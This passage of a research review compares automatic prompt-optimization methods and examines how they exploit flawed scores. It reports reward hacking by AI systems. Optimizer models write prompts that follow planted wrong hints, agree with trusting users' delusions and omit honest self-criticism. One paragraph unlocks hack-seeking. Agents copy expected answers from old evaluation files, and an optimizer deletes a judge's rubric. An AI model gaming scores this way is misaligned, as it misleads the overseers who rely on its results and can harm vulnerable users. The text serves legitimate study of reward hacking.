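This was probably not proxy exploitation in the report's sense. When Yang and colleagues set aside a validation set, accuracy on it rose and fell with training accuracy. The training score was inflated, but the instructions with the highest training scores were still the better ones.

Even ordinary sentences with similar meanings scored very differently. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored only 49.4%. Differences like these have little to do with meaning, so a search restricted to plain English can still fit the quirks of one executor model.

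### Temperature

Yang and colleagues ran the loop with the optimizer model at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, on GSM8K and a task about sports. A temperature of 1 worked best on both. At 0 and 0.5, the model often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps, and they attributed this to a lack of exploration. At 1.5 and 2, it more often ignored the earlier instructions in the meta-prompt, so accuracy did not rise steadily.

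A higher temperature may therefore weaken the prior's restraint without producing more extreme solutions. In a loop, the model samples from probabilities that also depend on the scored history, so raising the temperature weakens the influence of that history as well as the prior's. Unusual proposals become more likely, but the optimizer becomes worse at exploiting the score. The ablation tracks accuracy, not the gap between training and test accuracy, so it doesn't show at which temperature OPRO overfits most.

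### Replications with other models

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with smaller open models, using the same model as optimizer and executor.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 24.3% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama-2-13b | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-2-70b | 39.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% |

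OPRO did worse than a stock phrase on three of the four open models but better on the much stronger Gemini-Pro, where the search took 21 hours. Its result on Llama-2-13b ranged from 10.4% to 31.2% depending on which of four wordings of the meta-prompt it used. If an optimizer this weak seemed to avoid extreme solutions, that would be very little evidence that pretraining priors were restraining it.

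*Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) found similar results using OPRO as a baseline on several tasks. OPRO's prompts sometimes made small models perform much worse, and one such drop, on hate-speech detection with Gemma 2 9B, recurred in three reruns. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, OPRO improved performance strongly on two question-answering tasks and slightly on hate speech, but did some harm on a fourth task.

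The way the loop presents information also matters. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared designs on four Big-Bench Hard tasks with three pairs of models. Adding a written reflection on past errors to the scores lowered accuracy in all 15 comparisons, though never by much more than two points. The paper also tested a limit on how many words the optimizer model could change per step, which tightened during the run. For freshly written prompts, this limit raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points in the three pairs. Without it, the models did not choose the best step size, so some of the useful restraint had to come from the meta-prompt.

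In the most informative recent study, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of loop with a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model reads the answers produced with the current prompt, writes criticism and revises the prompt. They ran this loop for 100 steps on 30 training questions, a setting in which ordinary gradient training would be expected to memorize the sample. The loop did not overfit, and accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes through them as after one.

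This is weak evidence of restraint, because the optimizer hardly responded to whether the training answers were correct. Replacing the correct answers in the training feedback with incorrect ones caused no significant drop in test accuracy on any of three tasks. After 100 steps of training on consistently wrong answers, the prompts had not learned those either. The loop mostly added general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short, and hardly responded to individual questions. An optimizer that largely ignores its training signal will not overfit to it, but it also isn't under much optimization pressure.

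Melcer and colleagues note the contrast with OPRO, whose scores kept improving over many steps. They suggest that newer models write a fairly complex prompt at the first step, while older ones made more gradual changes. Selection may also matter, since OPRO keeps the top 20 of up to 1,600 scored instructions. In a follow-up on logic puzzles, Melcer and colleagues generated one to five variants per step and kept a new prompt only if it did better on validation questions. Results improved with the number of variants, though the correlation was weak.

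### Choosing tokens by gradient or by reward

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for a few "trigger" tokens to put after every input. In one task the input is a film review, and the model fills in a blank after the triggers with a word that stands for a positive or a negative verdict. Inside the model, each token w is represented by a list of numbers called its embedding, e(w). One update works as follows:

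1. Take one trigger position and calculate the gradient g of log p(correct verdict) with respect to the embedding at that position.
2. For every token w in the vocabulary, calculate e(w) · g, which estimates how much swapping in w would raise that log-probability.
3. Try the 10 or 100 tokens with the highest estimates on a new batch of reviews, and keep whichever gives the correct verdicts the highest probability.

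The best triggers for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, it classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with the handwritten template "this movie was".

The update does not reward grammar. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, and hardly any of them are English. Unless readable strings score much higher, the best string a search finds will almost certainly be unreadable.

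*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, a method that keeps a second version of the prompt whose embeddings can take any values. Each step rounds this version to the nearest real tokens, calculates the gradient for the rounded prompt and applies it to the unrounded one. Small changes can therefore add up over many steps until the nearest token changes. The researchers also included fluency in the objective, but gave it a weight of only 0.3% in the main tests, and none of the methods they compared produced coherent English.

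*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) needs no gradients from the executor model. It inserts a small trainable layer into a frozen GPT-2-type model, which then picks two or five tokens one at a time. The executor model runs the finished prompt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the layer to make high-scoring choices more likely. The tokens come from a pretrained language model, yet one of the learned prompts reads "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". So having a pretrained model propose prompts does not keep them readable once training can change the model. OPRO's prompts stay readable at least partly because the model that proposes them is not trained during the search.

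Deng and colleagues also tested how making prompts more readable affected performance when rewriting Yelp reviews with the opposite sentiment while keeping their content. They restricted the choice of tokens to get fluent prompts such as "I love my life (". Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a language model has at each token, fell from about 254,000 to 82. The score for preserving content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4.

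### Score reached per evaluation

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) compared prompt optimization methods at equal budgets in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. Their method, ProTeGi, is an early version of the criticize-and-revise loop and uses no gradients. A language model explains why a prompt failed on certain examples and rewrites it, and the best four prompts go into the next round. One competing method used a language model to paraphrase prompts without being given any errors. The other used reinforcement learning to add, paraphrase, swap or delete phrases.

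Every method got the same number of evaluations per candidate prompt, between 12 and 50, on four classification tasks, including hate speech and sarcasm detection. On test examples, ProTeGi scored an average of 3.9 points higher than paraphrasing and 8.2 points higher than the phrase edits. The phrase edits produced scrambled prompts like "Hate speech following text?" and barely beat the starting prompt on two tasks.

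At this budget, language-model proposals gave more true reward per evaluation. But the comparison reports only test scores, not the proxy reward each method reached, so it can't show whether the advantage came from restraint or better search. Better search seems more likely, because neither rival method used the errors to decide what to change. With 12 repeats and six evaluations per candidate, the advantage over paraphrasing was only one or two points on three tasks, and five on the fourth. ProTeGi's test scores peaked after about three steps on all four tasks, which Pryzant and colleagues attribute to overfitting or getting stuck.

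Deng and colleagues compared prompting methods on seven classification tasks, using 16 training examples per class but no matched budget. The methods that produce unreadable prompts had both the best and worst averages, with RLPrompt at 75.8% and AutoPrompt at 56.7%. Prompts written by hand averaged 68.6%, and GrIPS, which edits human-written instructions phrase by phrase, averaged 69.4%.

No study here ran OPRO and a gradient search on the same task with the same budget, but the two methods process a similar order of magnitude of examples. In a full OPRO run on GSM8K, the executor model answers about 420,000 questions, though the loop found "Let's do the math!" after about 12,500. A PEZ gradient search on film reviews took 5,000 steps with 32 reviews each, or 160,000 in all. A gradient gives information about every token in the vocabulary, rather than the single number an OPRO evaluation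 yields, but computing it requires access to the model's weights.

### Does readability protect against overfitting?

Theoretical results suggest some protection against overfitting. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that overfitting is common when data is scarce, and that accuracy on the training sample may then be an unreliable guide. *ESPO* (2026), which proposes another prompt optimizer, credits Madras and colleagues with bounds showing that a perplexity penalty prevents overfitting.

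The simplest bound of this kind shows what such a penalty can do. Fix a probability P for every possible prompt before looking at the data, for example the probability a language model gives it. Then with 95% confidence, no prompt's expected accuracy on new questions is lower than its accuracy on n training questions by more than

√( (ln(1/P) + 3) / 2n ).

RLPrompt's perplexities and OPRO's 260 training questions give a bound of 22 percentage points for a fluent five-token prompt, where ln(1/P) is 5 × ln 82, or about 22. For five tokens of gibberish, ln(1/P) is about 62 and the bound is 35 points. A fluent fifteen-token prompt has ln(1/P) of about 66 and a bound of 36 points, slightly worse than the gibberish. The bound depends on the probability of the whole prompt, so a long readable instruction can have more room to overfit than a short unreadable one. These are worst-case figures, and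 real gaps are usually smaller.

The experiments are consistent with this. AutoPrompt's five odd tokens scored 91.2% on the development reviews used to select them and 91.4% on the test reviews. In the Yelp task, human ratings of the rewritten reviews improved along with the score. RLPrompt's mostly unreadable prompts beat hand-written prompts on content (4.41 against 4.25 out of 5) and style (4.68 against 4.38), with slightly lower fluency.

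Unreadable prompts also transfer to other models. A two-token prompt that RLPrompt learned on RoBERTa-base scored 88.2% there and 89.9% on the larger RoBERTa-large. Prompts learned on RoBERTa-large transferred less well, falling from 90.7% to 76.8% on the smallest version. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used gradient search to produce garbled versions of a text, and reports that models given these versions kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one question set and 61.6% on another. However, the search had picked strings that several models could decode, which accounts for some of the transfer.

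Wen and colleagues come close to a comparison at equal proxy reward. They optimized prompts for film reviews on GPT-2 Large and used them on other models without further training. FluentPrompt is a gradient method that combines a fluency penalty with random noise.

| Method | GPT-2 Large (source) | T5, 3B | OPT, 2.7B | OPT, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 80.8% | 52.8% | 72.5% | 58.7% |
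| AutoPrompt variant | 87.6% | 56.0% | 73.7% | 65.3% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3% | 55.6% | 70.4% | 61.7% |
| PEZ, no fluency term | 88.1% | 61.1% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| PEZ, fluency term | 88.1% | 63.3% | 77.2% | 72.4% |

The four methods score within a point of each other on the source model but differ by more than ten points on the largest OPT model. Adding the fluency term to PEZ helped a little, but by less than the margin of error. FluentPrompt, which also penalizes disfluency, transferred worst to both OPT models. The search method therefore seems to have mattered more than the fluency term, though the penalty was so light that the table can't show how readable prompts would have performed.

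Readable prompts also have a mixed record. OPRO's "Take a deep breath" instruction also beat the stock phrases on two other sets of math problems, and *GEPA* (2025) reports strong generalization for instructions that a language model wrote after reflecting on errors. But an earlier automatic search had found, for another model, a wordier version of "Let's think step by step." that stresses being sure of the answer. When Yang and colleagues tried it on PaLM 2-L, it scored only 58.8%, two points below "Let's solve the problem."

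A prompt search can select a readable instruction that is irrelevant to the task. In the replication by Zhang and colleagues, the winning instruction for Llama-2-7b was "The correlation is present". It has nothing to do with school mathematics, yet it beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on the test questions. The search on Llama-2-70b selected the same sentence, but there it scored 11 points lower than "Let's think step by step".

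### Exploits in plain English

A score can be misleading because of overfitting to a sample, but it can also be flawed in a way that every sample shares. Fresh test questions from the same source won't reveal a flaw of this kind.

Gradient search can exploit such flaws. Wen and colleagues also used PEZ to find prompts for an image generator. The proxy reward was how well the prompt matched a target picture according to CLIP, a model that compares text with images. A larger CLIP model, which the search did not use, then scored how well the generated picture matched the target. Allowing more tokens always improved the proxy reward, but the independent score was best at 16 tokens.

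Deng and colleagues warn of another exploit in classification. If the reward is the probability of the correct label, the search may find a prompt that pushes the model toward one label regardless of the input. They therefore designed a reward that rises sharply when the model classifies an example correctly, so that extreme confidence in one class would not earn a high reward.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a similar exploit, written in fluent English. One task Melcer and colleagues used is a logic puzzle about who is lying, in which the answer for some people is "unknown". That answer is rarely right, and the model gives it too often. One of the best prompts from the loop included the instruction to "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely" and the false claim that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The claim came from a run in which a language model acting as critic misjudged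 a puzzle, and the loop added the mistake to the prompt as a general rule.

The researchers call this prevalence hacking: the prompt improves accuracy on the common answers at the expense of the rare one. They tested the prompt's eight parts separately, and this part affected accuracy. When the feedback came from the true answers, the loop typically wrote softer and more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The model often followed that advice only partly, and test accuracy was lower. The false instruction did better on the held-out puzzles because "unknown" is as rare there as in training. It would presumably do worse than the softer advice on a set where many puzzles have no definite answer.

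A pretrained model's preference for normal prose did not prevent this, since a confident false instruction is normal prose. The exploit was easy to find, though, because the instruction was readable. Anyone who knows the puzzles can see that it is wrong, whereas a reader can't tell why "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" works.

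## Prompt evolution and reinforcement learning on rewards with planted loopholes

Proxy exploitation is easier to measure when experimenters build the flaw into the score, because they know what an exploit looks like and can count how often it happens. Biddulph and Carroll planted flaws in the scores for three tasks and compared GEPA, a prompt optimizer, with reinforcement learning on each. They mainly wanted to know whether optimized prompts reveal reward hacking more clearly than a trained model's written reasoning does, so the comparison between the optimizers is partly a by-product.

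### How GEPA searches

GEPA (short for "Genetic-Pareto") keeps a pool of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before each task. The pool starts with a single prompt. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, each round had four steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool, and the executor model attempts ten training tasks with it.
2. The optimizer model reads the prompt, the tasks, the executor's responses and their scores, and writes a new prompt.
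3. The executor attempts the same ten tasks with the new prompt. If the average score has not improved, GEPA discards the new prompt.
4. If it has improved, GEPA scores the new prompt on 50 validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

The rule for picking a prompt in the first step keeps the search from concentrating on one early success. GEPA considers only prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task, a set known as the Pareto frontier. It picks among these at random, favoring prompts that lead on more tasks. It can therefore build on a prompt with a poor average score if that prompt does well on a task where others fail. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

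OPRO mostly gives its optimizer model old instructions and their overall scores. GEPA's optimizer model also receives individual responses. This makes a flawed score much easier to detect, since a correct answer with a score of zero is a strong clue.

Each run was limited to 1,000 scored attempts. Scoring the first prompt uses 50 of them, a discarded rewrite uses 20, and an accepted one uses 70, so a run can try between 13 and 47 rewrites, which is very little search. If the optimizer model had a 1% chance of proposing an exploit in each rewrite, more than 60% of runs would never propose one, even with 47 rewrites.

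*GEPA* reports higher final scores than a standard reinforcement learning method reached with 24,000 rollouts. Biddulph and Carroll found that GEPA tended to do worse than reinforcement learning on their flawed rewards. This difference would be expected if language models hold back from exploits, but it is only suggestive because the two papers also used different tasks.

### Three tasks with a known flaw

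The executor was always Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus each served as the optimizer model, with three runs per setting. The reinforcement learning runs trained the same Qwen model, without a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. All of these models sampled at a temperature of 1, so the experiments can't measure the effect of temperature.

*Hinted MMLU* uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The proxy reward goes to the hinted answer on those questions and to the correct answer on the rest. The true reward always goes to the correct answer. There are six kinds of hint: somebody's stated opinion, an earlier answer by the assistant, a black square beside one option, an answer in the question's metadata, a snippet of grading code, and a message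 that claims unauthorized access to the answer.

In *Targeted Sycophancy*, users ask about delusions, such as the belief that the same black car is watching them from every corner. Summaries of past conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. The proxy reward scores responses to skeptical users on criteria such as offering a realistic explanation, pointing out the lack of evidence and showing empathy, but it rewards agreement with trusting users. The true reward applies the criteria for skeptical users to everyone.

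*Word Chain* asks for the shortest chain between two words in which each neighboring pair belongs to a set phrase, as STEP and GAME do in "step up your game". The executor must also list reasons why its own phrases might be invalid. A language model grades the whole response, so an executor that admits a weakness risks a score of zero. The true reward averages the grader's score for the chain without the commentary and a score for genuine self-criticism.

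The hacking rate is the share of responses that use the planted exploit where one is available. The exploit is giving the hinted answer in Hinted MMLU, agreeing with a trusting user's delusion in Targeted Sycophancy, and leaving out unqualified self-criticism in Word Chain.

In the first two tasks, an executor can gain only limited proxy reward without using the exploit. In Hinted MMLU, an executor that ignores every hint and answers every question correctly gets a proxy reward of only 0.5. Honest answers in Targeted Sycophancy have a similar limit because they earn almost nothing with trusting users. Any method that scores well above 0.5 must therefore have used the exploit, so comparing true reward at equal proxy reward can hardly distinguish optimizers. A restrained optimizer would get a lower proxy reward. Word Chain allows a more informative comparison because an executor can also raise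 its proxy reward by finding shorter valid chains.

### What the best prompts did

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA in four versions. The plain version uses nearly the standard optimizer prompt. The second adds an instruction to look for reward-hacking strategies. The third keeps that instruction and also shows the optimizer model how a "teacher", a copy of the executor already trained by reinforcement learning, responded to each task and how it scored. The fourth adds the teacher's reasoning. These are the results for the highest-scoring prompt on each task and kind of hint:

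| Task | Teacher | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, stated opinion | no | 0.87 | 0.38 | 96% |
| Hinted MMLU, earlier answer | no | 0.86 | 0.40 | 94% |
| Hinted MMLU, black square | no | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Hinted MMLU, metadata | yes | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Hinted MMLU, grading code | yes | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Hinted MMLU, unauthorized access | yes | 0.90 | 0.38 | 94% |
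| Targeted Sycophancy | yes | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | yes | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

A language model with fixed weights can write prompts that exploit a flawed score almost completely. The exploits are also selective, since the Hinted MMLU figures imply that the executor still correctly answered roughly 80% of the questions without hints. They can be short too. The grading-code prompt kept a proxy reward of 0.87 after Biddulph and Carroll cut it to 208 characters, most of which were an instruction to the executor to follow the code "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy".

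All eight prompts came from runs with the added instruction. By itself this is weak evidence that the instruction mattered, because three of the four versions had it. This outcome would have a 10% chance even if all versions were equally good.

The highest-scoring prompts are also more extreme than typical ones. In a test of prompt editing, Biddulph and Carroll report an average hacking rate of 47% and an average true reward of 0.39 for Word Chain, apparently for runs with the added instruction but no teacher.

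### Why plain GEPA scored lower

Plain GEPA found the exploit readily in Hinted MMLU but much less often in the other two tasks, where only one run in nine reached a hacking rate above 60%. By contrast, every saved Targeted Sycophancy model from reinforcement learning had a hacking rate of at least 20%. In two of the three tasks, no prompt from any version of GEPA matched the proxy reward that reinforcement learning achieved.

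Biddulph and Carroll plot the average proxy rewards as curves and tabulate how much each change to GEPA added to the final proxy reward:

| Change to GEPA | Hinted MMLU | Targeted Sycophancy | Word Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to look for hacks | +0.060 | +0.045 | +0.059 |
| Teacher's responses and scores | −0.015 | +0.044 | +0.177 |
| Teacher's reasoning | +0.005 | +0.036 | −0.112 |

Only the first figure for Hinted MMLU and the +0.177 for Word Chain are statistically significant after correction for nine comparisons. Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain had nine runs per version, so moderate effects there could easily go undetected.

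Plain GEPA's lower proxy reward is weak evidence of restraint, because GEPA had a much smaller budget than reinforcement learning. The training settings allow for about 20,000 scored attempts in Hinted MMLU, 40,000 in Word Chain and 160,000 in Targeted Sycophancy, or roughly 20 to 160 times GEPA's budget. In Targeted Sycophancy, training saved a copy of the model every ten steps, or about every 10,000 attempts, so even the earliest saved model had presumably used ten times GEPA's whole budget.

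Word Chain would allow a fairer comparison because training saved a copy of the model every two steps, or about 800 attempts, which is close to GEPA's 1,000. But the reward curves compare GEPA only with fully trained models. The saved copies could also show which method keeps more true reward at the same proxy reward, which would be most informative on Word Chain.

In some runs, the optimizer model found the exploit and was willing to propose it, but reward was lost because the executor didn't carry it out. GEPA scored lowest in Hinted MMLU when the hint was an earlier answer by the assistant. The user's message in that setting says "Don't anchor on your previous response", which contradicts a system prompt that calls for repeating the answer. When Biddulph and Carroll removed those words for one optimized prompt, its proxy reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87, and to 0.98 on the hinted questions.

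The teacher's effect in Word Chain suggests that the optimizer models explored poorly without it, as Biddulph and Carroll suspected. Once the models had seen high-scoring responses, they wrote prompts that scored much better. Some of that gain may not come from the planted exploit. The best Word Chain prompt also recommends using linking words such as "the" and "in", and gives "eat the" as an example of a phrase. "Eat the" is not the kind of set phrase the task requires, so the prompt seems to exploit a lenient grader, a second loophole that nobody planted. The hacking rate does not include this second exploit, which may even raise the true reward, because half of the true reward comes from the same grader.

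Prompt evolution and reinforcement learning both start from a pretraining prior, so comparing them does not show how an optimizer without one would behave. Reinforcement learning also started from a pretrained model and explored by sampling from it. The methods differ in whether the weights can change, how many attempts they get, and which model makes the proposals.

### What one added instruction changed

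Biddulph and Carroll attribute the optimizer models' reluctance to suggest hacks to alignment training. If they are right, plain GEPA's results partly reflect how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose to align their models, and not only pretraining.

The standard optimizer prompt already encouraged the models to be creative, to check whether the current instructions were rewarded, and to depart from them if not. The added paragraph asked for reward-hacking strategies and required the models to write whatever maximized reward, "whether or not these strategies are actually reward hacks". It also explained that the environment was simulated, that nobody would be harmed, and that the findings would help fix the reward.

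The resulting increase in proxy reward, about 0.05 to 0.06 in each task, fits the explanation from alignment training but doesn't establish it. The paragraph both gives permission and reveals that an exploit may exist. Even a model with no alignment training would probably write more exploits after reading about them, because text tends to stay on its topic. One could separate these effects by giving permission without mentioning hacks, or by running the loop with an optimizer model that has only been pretrained.

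Reluctance also can't fully explain where plain GEPA failed. An aligned model might well hold back more in Targeted Sycophancy than in Hinted MMLU, because encouraging a delusion looks worse than following a hint in a quiz. But the Targeted Sycophancy exploit is also harder to discover. The optimizer model has to detect that agreement is rewarded only with some users, then identify those users from old conversation summaries. In Hinted MMLU, ten scored examples make the exploit almost obvious, and 95% of the prompts across all four versions described the correct hack.

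Even the exploits that plain GEPA rarely found were not very improbable. If one run in nine finds an exploit and each run makes 13 to 47 rewrites, the chance per rewrite is roughly 0.3% to 0.9%. Nine runs are too few for a good estimate, but this is far above the one-in-a-million chance at which a prior offers strong protection. Anyone who can edit the optimizer prompt can also use one paragraph to weaken whatever held the models back.

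### Prompts that cause hacking indirectly

GEPA's prompts usually describe the exploit openly, so a person can delete it. In Word Chain, a language model told about the specific hack edited the prompts, which lowered the average hacking rate from 47% to 25% and raised true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. An editor given only a general definition of hacking lowered the rate only to 43% and raised true reward only to 0.41, because it did not count instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" as hacking.

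Biddulph and Carroll never saw a GEPA prompt that was completely unreadable, but a few caused hacking without describing it. Most of these were what remained after the editor had removed the main description of the hack. One prompt described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the executor then copied the answer in the grading code more often. Another included an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the executor to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

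In an early version of Word Chain, GEPA itself sometimes combined two innocent-looking rules: never use a weak connection, and always make the chain three words long. When no good three-word chain existed, the executor typically used a weak connection without disclosing it. A prior over prompts offers little protection here, because the optimizer model proposes ordinary text that causes unusual behavior.

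That early version also contained a common exploit of the kind discussed in the section on the formal argument. Its request for self-criticism was less forceful, and the executor rarely criticized itself regardless of the system prompt. The optimized prompts did not need to mention the hack because the starting model already did it.

### Gaming a judge without being told to

Biddulph and Carroll planted the exploits in their experiments, and most of their GEPA runs included an instruction to look for them. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) looked for gaming without planted exploits or such an instruction. They compared TextGrad, which repeatedly criticizes and rewrites a single prompt, with their own method, PrefPO. PrefPO draws two prompts from a pool and has a language model decide which one's output better meets written criteria. A second call then uses the feedback to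 rewrite the losing prompt and adds the result to the pool.

The task was to improve 148 requests whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a compulsory last line. The researchers selected requests on which GPT-4o, the executor, failed at least once in 20 tries. GPT-5 wrote the new prompts for both optimizers, and each optimizer had 15 rounds.

Singhal and colleagues use "prompt hacking" to mean adding restrictions that the criteria don't require, in order to pass more reliably. For example, if the criterion is at least 50 sentences, a hacked prompt might require exactly 65. They had GPT-4.1 judge each prompt against its criteria for any unnecessary restriction on structure or format, and took the majority of three votes.

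| Prompts | Passed all 20 tries | Length relative to original | Flagged as hacking | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 0%, by selection | 1 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7% | 2.2 | 31% | 26% |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 4.7 | 37.2% | 47% |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 14.7 | 85.8% | 87% |

TextGrad and PrefPO reached almost the same pass rate with the same model writing the prompts, so they can be compared at nearly equal proxy reward. Pretraining was identical, so the gap between 37% and 86% must come from the design of the loop. Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one, and that changes build up less when each round rewrites only the losing prompt.

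Much of the gap between TextGrad and PrefPO may exist simply because TextGrad writes far more rules, not because it is better at finding loopholes. The judge flagged 12.8% of the untouched requests, including one that asked for a response in English although no criterion concerned language. If every stretch of text as long as the original request had the same 12.8% chance of containing something the judge would flag, the resulting rates would be those in the last column of the table, which are close to the observed ones.

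It is also unclear how many of these prompts count as proxy exploitation. A prompt that asks for 65 sentences still produces a text that meets the real requirement, and a careful person might leave a similar safety margin. Singhal and colleagues argue that the extra rules make responses worse in ways the score does not capture, but they did not measure response quality, and no human checked the judge's verdicts on hacking.

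Some cases are hard to defend, though. One request was for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a required last line. TextGrad turned it into 4,002 characters of rules that banned apostrophes, contractions, accented letters and a title. PrefPO's version had 350 characters and also passed every time.

PrefPO-Minimal adds an instruction to change as little as possible. The instruction lowered the hacking rate from 37% to 31%, but it also lowered the pass rate from 82% to 76%. A KL penalty can reduce scores in the same way.

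### Loops in commercial use

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports clearer exploitation. Wahi describes several months of running automatic prompt optimization on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In the case from the first section, where the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision, a judge compared the assistant's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's. The optimizer model added a fixed preamble filled with the judge's preferred terms to every explanation.

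The figures come from a single run on a small test set. Most suites that used this kind of judge had fewer than 20 cases. At that size, 23.1% must be 3 cases out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, so the judge can't have scored the same number of cases before and after. Some of the increase may come from that difference.

In another loop, the optimizer model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, aiming to make its ratings match reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". The judge's answers no longer had the required format, and the evaluation program silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the prompt with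 the missing guide. Random editing would rarely delete exactly one whole section, but people and language models often use placeholders to shorten long documents, so the prior probably made this destructive edit more likely.

In a third loop, the optimizer model deleted correct rules about tax clauses because a software bug had reversed some of the human labels. The assistant lost points whenever it correctly reported a missing clause. The optimizer model had no way to distinguish these penalties from penalties for real mistakes, so even a model optimizing only for accuracy would have done much the same.

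Adding standard terminology, abbreviating a document and removing a rule that seems to cause errors are all routine edits, so none of these rewrites looks like cheating in the way that encouraging a delusion does. This may be why Wahi and Singhal and colleagues saw so much gaming without asking for it, while Biddulph and Carroll's optimizer models seemed reluctant. If so, alignment training restrains an optimizer model only when the model recognizes that what it is doing is an exploit.

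The executor can also cheat regardless of what the optimizer model proposes. In early runs, Wahi's contract-reviewing agents could read files from previous evaluations. They copied the expected answers from those files and got a perfect score on 47 cases. Without file access, the same agent scored 68.1%.

Wahi collected these incidents while pursuing other goals, with models from a single developer, so they don't show how often such loops go wrong. In roughly fifty rounds of optimization, automatic checks rejected or reversed thirteen changes. Six of these were rewrites that a language model had approved but that lowered the measured score. On the largest suite, with 100 cases, no check was triggered, and the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points on the 19 that the optimizer model never saw.

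## Simulated regulations: four search methods with the same number of attempts

In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, reinforcement learning had at least 20 times as many attempts as GEPA, so its higher scores were weak evidence about restraint. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu et al., 2026) compares reinforcement learning with three search methods that keep the model's weights fixed. All four methods started from the same model, and each had 60 attempts at the same tasks. The tasks are simulated regulations, and an exploit is a plan that obeys the rules as written but defeats their purpose.

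### A regulation as a flawed score

The benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. In each one, the model reads a description of the regulation, its own role, a list of constraints and a table of points. In the airline environment, for example, a traveler earns one point for every dollar saved on the fare and 50 points for arriving. The model, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes a plan in ordinary prose, which is then scored as follows:

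1. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It matches the plan to a fixed list of possible actions, which Qwen never sees.
2. The simulator estimates the consequences from hidden rules about what each action does.
3. A separate call adds up the points.
4. When a plan succeeds in exploiting a loophole, Gemini writes a patch, a new rule meant to close it. In the methods that work in rounds, the patch joins the constraints for the next one.

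The points are the proxy reward. SocioHack has no independent measure of true reward, so Liu and colleagues mainly count how many known loopholes each method finds.

The 32 Historical environments are real regulations with their later amendments removed, and those amendments serve as the answer key. One is SEC Rule 10b5-1, on share sales by company insiders. The 20 Synthetic environments are invented institutions with planted loopholes. A language model created the 20 Fictional environments by moving the Synthetic ones to fantasy worlds, keeping the same rules, points and hidden dynamics. For example, a hospital became a "restoration sanctum" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 460*).

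### Four ways to spend 60 attempts

*Best-of-n* draws all 60 plans from the starting model at once and gets no patches. In the formal argument, best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring output, but here every loophole in the 60 plans counts, so the method in effect surveys what the starting model already writes.

*Iterated prompting* keeps the weights fixed but works in rounds, with the growing list of patches in the prompt. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the prompt doesn't include earlier plans or their scores. The model therefore sees only what is now forbidden, without the successful examples that OPRO would give it to imitate.

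*EvoPrompt* breeds new solutions from old ones. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, designed it to search for prompts. Its genetic version starts with a population of N prompts, some written by people and some by a language model, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. A prompt with 90% accuracy is 1.5 times as likely to become a parent as one with 60%.
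2. Have a language model combine the parents into a new prompt (crossover), then change parts of the result (mutation).
3. After producing N new prompts, merge them with the old ones and keep the best N.

Most of the selection pressure comes from the last step, which discards half the prompts each round. Guo and colleagues use a language model for crossover and mutation to keep the prompts coherent.

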